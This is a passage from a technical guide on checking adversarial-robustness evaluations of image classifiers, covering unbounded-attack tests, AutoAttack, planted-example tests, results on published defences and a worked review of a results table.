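In the second row, a failure raises the probability from 50% to 95%, while a pass lowers it only to 37%. The third row describes evaluators who often make mistakes that matter only at large budgets, such as leaving the step size at 2/255. In that case a failure is much weaker evidence, and a pass is almost no evidence at all. False alarms of this kind seem to have occurred for three of the six recent models that Pintor and colleagues tested.

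The value of a pass also depends on which fault the evaluator suspects. If the gradients are zero everywhere, as they can be when the defence includes a rounding step, PGD started from the unmodified image almost always fails the test, so a pass nearly rules that fault out. If the gradients are noisy or imbalanced, the attack can easily pass, so a pass barely changes the probability that the evaluation is unreliable.

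## Using the test alongside bounded evaluations

A bounded evaluation estimates how robust a model is at the budget for which its designers claim robustness, such as 8/255. The unbounded-attack test checks whether the attack behind that estimate can find adversarial examples at all. An attack can pass the test and still miss most of the errors near an image, so a careful evaluation also needs checks within the small budget.

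### What each evaluation measures

Suppose a CIFAR-10 defence keeps 52% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. An adversarial example counts against that figure only if it lies within 8/255 of the original image. Carlini and colleagues apply this rule to attackers, noting that researchers may learn something from larger changes, but that such changes don't break a defence claimed to withstand only smaller ones. An unbounded attack deliberately ignores the claimed limit, so its successes don't count against the defence. If accuracy at ε = 1 is 0%, the 52% figure can be kept for now. If it is 20%, most of the reason to trust the 52% is gone, but the test doesn't provide a better figure.

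The bounded and unbounded runs have to use the same attack, with the same loss and gradient handling. Only the budget and the settings that scale with it should change. If the 52% came from PGD, a different attack that reaches 0% at ε = 1 provides no evidence about that figure.

### An order of work

It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least computation. Twenty steps of PGD on 300 images take 6,000 gradient computations. Square, a black-box attack, normally tries up to 5,000 changes per image, so it may run the model 2.5 million times on 500 images.

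1. Compare the figures already measured. Accuracy should not rise under attack or with a larger budget, and it should respect the ceilings at large budgets.
2. Attack an undefended copy of the model, and inspect the defended model's gradients on a few images.
3. Run the unbounded-attack test on a few hundred images.
4. Run the same attack at the claimed budget, then double the number of steps.
5. Add attacks that search in other ways, and compare the results image by image.
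6. Plant an adversarial example inside the claimed budget and check that the strongest attack finds it.
7. Design an adaptive attack against the defence, and repeat steps 3 and 6 with it.

In step 5, variety matters more than the number of attacks. Carlini and colleagues point out that the Basic Iterative Method is nearly identical to PGD apart from the random start, so running both adds little. A transfer attack, which tries adversarial examples made on a similar model, adds more because it doesn't need the defence's gradients.

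If a check fails, the evaluator should repair the attack and start again from step 1, because a repair can introduce a new fault. The accuracy measured before the repair is still a valid upper bound on a deterministic model's robust accuracy, but it is no longer good evidence that the model is robust.

This rule applies to evaluations that support a defence. To refute a defence, an attack only has to produce enough adversarial examples within the budget, and anyone can verify those directly. It doesn't matter whether the attack would pass the other checks.

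Step 7 has no set number of attacks, but it is reasonable to stop once the strongest attack passes steps 3 and 6 and new attacks based on different ideas lower the combined accuracy by no more than one or two percentage points.

### What AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them.

| Attack | How it searches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
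| APGD-CE | PGD with an automatic step size and cross-entropy loss | Errors on images where the model is so confident that the gradient becomes zero |
| APGD-DLR | The same search with a loss based on logit differences | Errors hidden by noisy or misleading gradients |
| FAB | Treats the border between two classes as flat, moves just beyond it, then pulls back towards the original image | Errors near a sharply curved border, or where gradients are useless |
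| Square | Changes random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error | Errors that need finely coordinated changes, or more attempts than it is allowed |

The four attacks can give very different results on the same model. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence with 32.32% accuracy under its designers' PGD attack. Its accuracy fell to 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. Square is most useful when all the gradients are misleading, as with the denoising front end of Boytsov and colleagues.

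AutoAttack doesn't adapt to the defence. It has no step for replacing a non-differentiable component with a smooth one or for evading a detector. Its version for randomised models greatly overestimated the robustness of Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard evaluation. When it opened in 2020, it excluded models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random outputs and models that run an optimisation loop on each input. These exclusions roughly match the three forms of obfuscated gradients: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding. An AutoAttack score therefore deserves less trust for a defence of an excluded type than for a model on the leaderboard.

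### Planting an adversarial example inside the budget

An evaluator knows the correct result of the unbounded-attack test in advance, and Zimmermann and colleagues found a way to keep that advantage at a small budget. They modify the model so that every test image has an adversarial example within the budget, then check whether the attack finds it. For each image, the test works as follows:

1. Draw 999 random images from inside the allowed region, and one from a corner of it, where every pixel has moved up or down by the full budget. The corner image is the planted example.
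2. Run the original image and all of these through the network, and record the features that reach its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that the planted example falls in one class and the other images fall in the other. If the layer can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Move the border between the classes very close to the planted example, which makes it harder to find.
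5. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the modified model.
6. As a control, try 400 random changes within the budget.

The test score is the share of images for which the attack changes the model's answer. A perfect attack would score 1, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also rescale the new layer so that its logits have a similar range to the original logits. Otherwise the modification could remove a fault that depends on very large logits.

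In this test, an attack has to find an error within 8/255, using the same feature layers that may have obstructed it in the original evaluation. It can't pass by leaving the region where the gradients are misleading, as it can at ε = 1.

Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If no version allows this, the attack fails the test. This procedure favours the attack, so the random control is essential. If the attack scores 0.96 and random changes score 0.80, the test was too easy to show much.

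Replacing the last layer may remove a fault in the original one, and the standard DLR loss doesn't work on the new model because it has only two classes. Defences without an ordinary last layer need their own version of the test.

### Results on thirteen published defences

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Eleven of the evaluations failed the test. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

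One of the two was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues. Its original attack scored 0.04. The evaluation code had not frozen the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using running averages, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. Freezing these layers and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score. The defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

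The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues, which rejects suspicious images. Detectors need both a regular version of the test, in which the detector accepts the planted example, and an inverted version, in which the detector rejects it and the attack has to produce an image that is rejected. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that also imitated the features of an ordinary image scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

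Two flawed evaluations passed the planted-example test. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the label the model had predicted instead of from the true label. When the model's prediction was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't detect this mistake because the modified model starts with 100% accuracy, so the predicted and true labels are always the same. Comparing each image's result before and after the attack would reveal the mistake, since an attacker never needs to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

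The other was the evaluation of Feature Scatter. Random changes succeeded on more than 75% of its images, even with 9,999 random images in step 1 instead of 999, so the test was too easy. Feature Scatter is also one of the four defences with imbalanced gradients that passed the unbounded-attack test. Another of the four, Adversarial Interpolation, was among the eleven whose original evaluations failed the planted-example test. The planted-example test therefore catches some, but not all, of the weak evaluations that the unbounded-attack test misses.

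Replacing the original attacks with stronger ones lowered accuracy by at least 12 percentage points for every defence, yet four of the stronger attacks still failed the test. The adversarial examples those four attacks produced refuted the original claims, but even stronger attacks may exist.

### Which check catches which failure

| Check | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with and without the attack | An attack weaker than no attack, as in one comparison for Sabre | Any attack that does some damage |
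| Unbounded-attack test | Zero gradients, steps that are too short, wrong clipping | Noisy gradients, or gradients that mislead only near the original image |
| Doubling the steps | An attack that stopped too early | An attack stuck in the wrong place |
| Gradient-free attack | Gradients that are zero or misleading | Masking in randomised models, which often defeat gradient-free attacks too |
| Transfer attack | Masking of any kind, if the two models share adversarial examples | Errors specific to the defended model |
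| AutoAttack | Badly chosen step sizes and losses | Faults that need an attack designed for the defence |
| Planted-example test | An attack that misses errors within the small budget | Wrong labels passed to the attack, and faults in the original last layer |
| Adaptive attack | Weaknesses that the evaluator suspects | Weaknesses that nobody has thought of |

### Reviewing an invented results table

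The following table is for a deterministic CIFAR-10 defence that predicts all ten classes. A reviewer receives the first three columns and gives a verdict in the last. The test set has 100 images of each class, and the Square result comes from the same AutoAttack run as the combined figure.

| Attack | Budget | Accuracy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88% | Plausible |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 61% | Plausible on its own |
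| PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 66% | Suspicious: weaker than one-step FGSM |
| PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 65% | Suspicious for the same reason |
| Square alone | 8/255 | 58% | Suspicious: stronger than PGD |
| AutoAttack, all four attacks | 8/255 | 60% | Impossible: higher than Square alone |
| PGD, 20 steps | 64/255 | 31% | Suspicious: far above other networks |
| PGD, 20 steps | 128/255 | 31% | Impossible as robust accuracy: the ceiling is 10% |
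| PGD, 20 steps | 255/255 | 31% | Impossible as robust accuracy: it must be 0% |

The last two results may accurately record what PGD achieved, but they can't be the model's true robust accuracy. PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 21% of the images at 128/255 and for exactly 31% at 255/255. The 60% AutoAttack figure, by contrast, must be a mistake in the scoring or reporting, because AutoAttack includes Square and any image that fails under Square also fails under AutoAttack.

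No proof rules out an accuracy of 31% at 64/255, but it needs an explanation because the adversarially trained networks described earlier had between 0% and about 8% at that budget.

The results at the three largest budgets may be identical because PGD's steps were too small to use the extra budget. If PGD started from the unmodified image and kept its step size at 2/255, all three runs were the same attack. Larger steps might bring the last result down to 0%.

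Steps that are too small would not explain the results at 8/255, because 20 steps of 2/255 are more than enough to reach the limit. FGSM and Square both beat PGD at that limit, so the gradients are probably misleading as well. An evaluator who corrected the step size, saw 0% at ε = 1 and stopped would leave this second fault in place. The one-point drop between 20 and 100 steps isn't very reassuring either, because PGD may have converged to a poor solution.

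The defence's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 58%, the lowest figure in the table at that budget. It may be much lower, because FGSM and Square could have fooled the model on different images. The model classified 88% of images correctly before any attack. FGSM lowered that by 27 percentage points and Square by 30. If the two attacks fooled the model on entirely different images, only 31% of images survived both.

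The reviewer can therefore reject any claim above 58% but can't yet conclude that the defence is useless. The reviewer should next ask for results on each image, an unbounded run with larger steps, and a gradient check followed by a repaired attack at 8/255. The planted-example test should then be run on the repaired attack.

### Three evaluations from 2026

Recent papers use parts of this sequence. *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, a study of a small simulated quantum model that detects tampering with power-grid measurements, makes its checks binding. One input per row of results has to pass four checks, or the study makes no robustness claim for that row:

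- PGD with a budget of 3, which is 20 times the largest budget in the main evaluation, must fool the model.
- SPSA, the gradient-free attack, must not reach a higher loss than PGD.
- PGD must reach a higher loss than a random change.
- The loss must not fall as the budget grows.

Blocking the claim is a sensible rule, because it stops researchers from reporting a failed check and then ignoring it. The checks are easier to pass than they look. The study carries its strongest attack forward from smaller budgets, so the loss in the last check can't fall as the budget grows unless the code has a bug. When each PGD run was judged separately, the loss fell at some point in 5 of 40 distinct cases.

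The high-budget check also lacks the guarantee that a full pixel-range attack has on images. The attacker can change only 16 of the 34 measurements, and none at the first time step, so it can't always turn one input into another. Failing this check would have justified an investigation but would not have proved that the attack was at fault. According to the study, passing its checks "is not evidence of worst-case robustness".

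*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* shows how much a gradient-free attack can reveal about random feature classifiers, which pass an image through thousands of random wave-like functions and combine the results in a linear layer. The Gaussian and Laplacian versions draw the frequencies of those waves from different distributions. The table gives the accuracy of a Gaussian classifier on clothing images and a Laplacian classifier on handwritten Japanese characters, each with 50,000 features.

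| Budget | Gaussian, PGD | Gaussian, SPSA | Laplacian, PGD | Laplacian, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 84.63% | 85.69% | 87.22% | 77.11% |
| 8/255 | 42.91% | 49.19% | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| 20/255 | 6.85% | 15.96% | 81.08% | 8.55% |
| 55/255 | 0.00% | 0.07% | 59.37% | 8.04% |

PGD is stronger than SPSA against the Gaussian classifier, as is normal. Against the Laplacian classifier, SPSA is stronger, and at 8/255 PGD overestimates accuracy by at least 54 percentage points. The study attributes this to the Laplacian version being much more likely to draw extreme frequencies. The resulting rapid waves make the gradient change direction over tiny distances. SPSA is less affected because it compares points farther apart.

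The Laplacian classifier's accuracy under PGD falls steadily with the budget, and 55/255 is too small for the grey-image ceiling to apply. Without SPSA, the model would have looked very robust. The study found no such reversal for its other models. However, all its attacks used cross-entropy loss, including APGD-CE, the only AutoAttack attack it ran, so a different loss might still lower some of the reported accuracies.

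Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) follow a more typical routine in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. They introduce A3, a small module that rescales the signals inside a network. To rule out obfuscated gradients, they check that accuracy falls with more attack steps and with larger perturbation budgets, and that Square is weaker than AutoAttack's three white-box attacks. A3 passes all three checks. The largest budget is 64/255, so the evaluation doesn't include an unbounded attack.

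Their own results at 8/255 still show that PGD overstates the benefit. The table gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Without A3 | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| With A3 | 57.01% | 47.28% |
| Trained with A3, module switched off for the test | 48.87% | 46.72% |

A3 adds 9.5 percentage points under PGD but only 3 under AutoAttack. Switching the module off after training removes about 8 points under PGD and barely half a point under AutoAttack. The module therefore mostly makes PGD less effective during testing, and most of the improvement that remains under AutoAttack comes from training. A defence that weakens PGD at every setting would also produce the consistent gap between the two PGD curves that Gonçalves and colleagues treat as further evidence against obfuscation. The planted-example test could help to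 tell whether A3 weakens PGD in this way.
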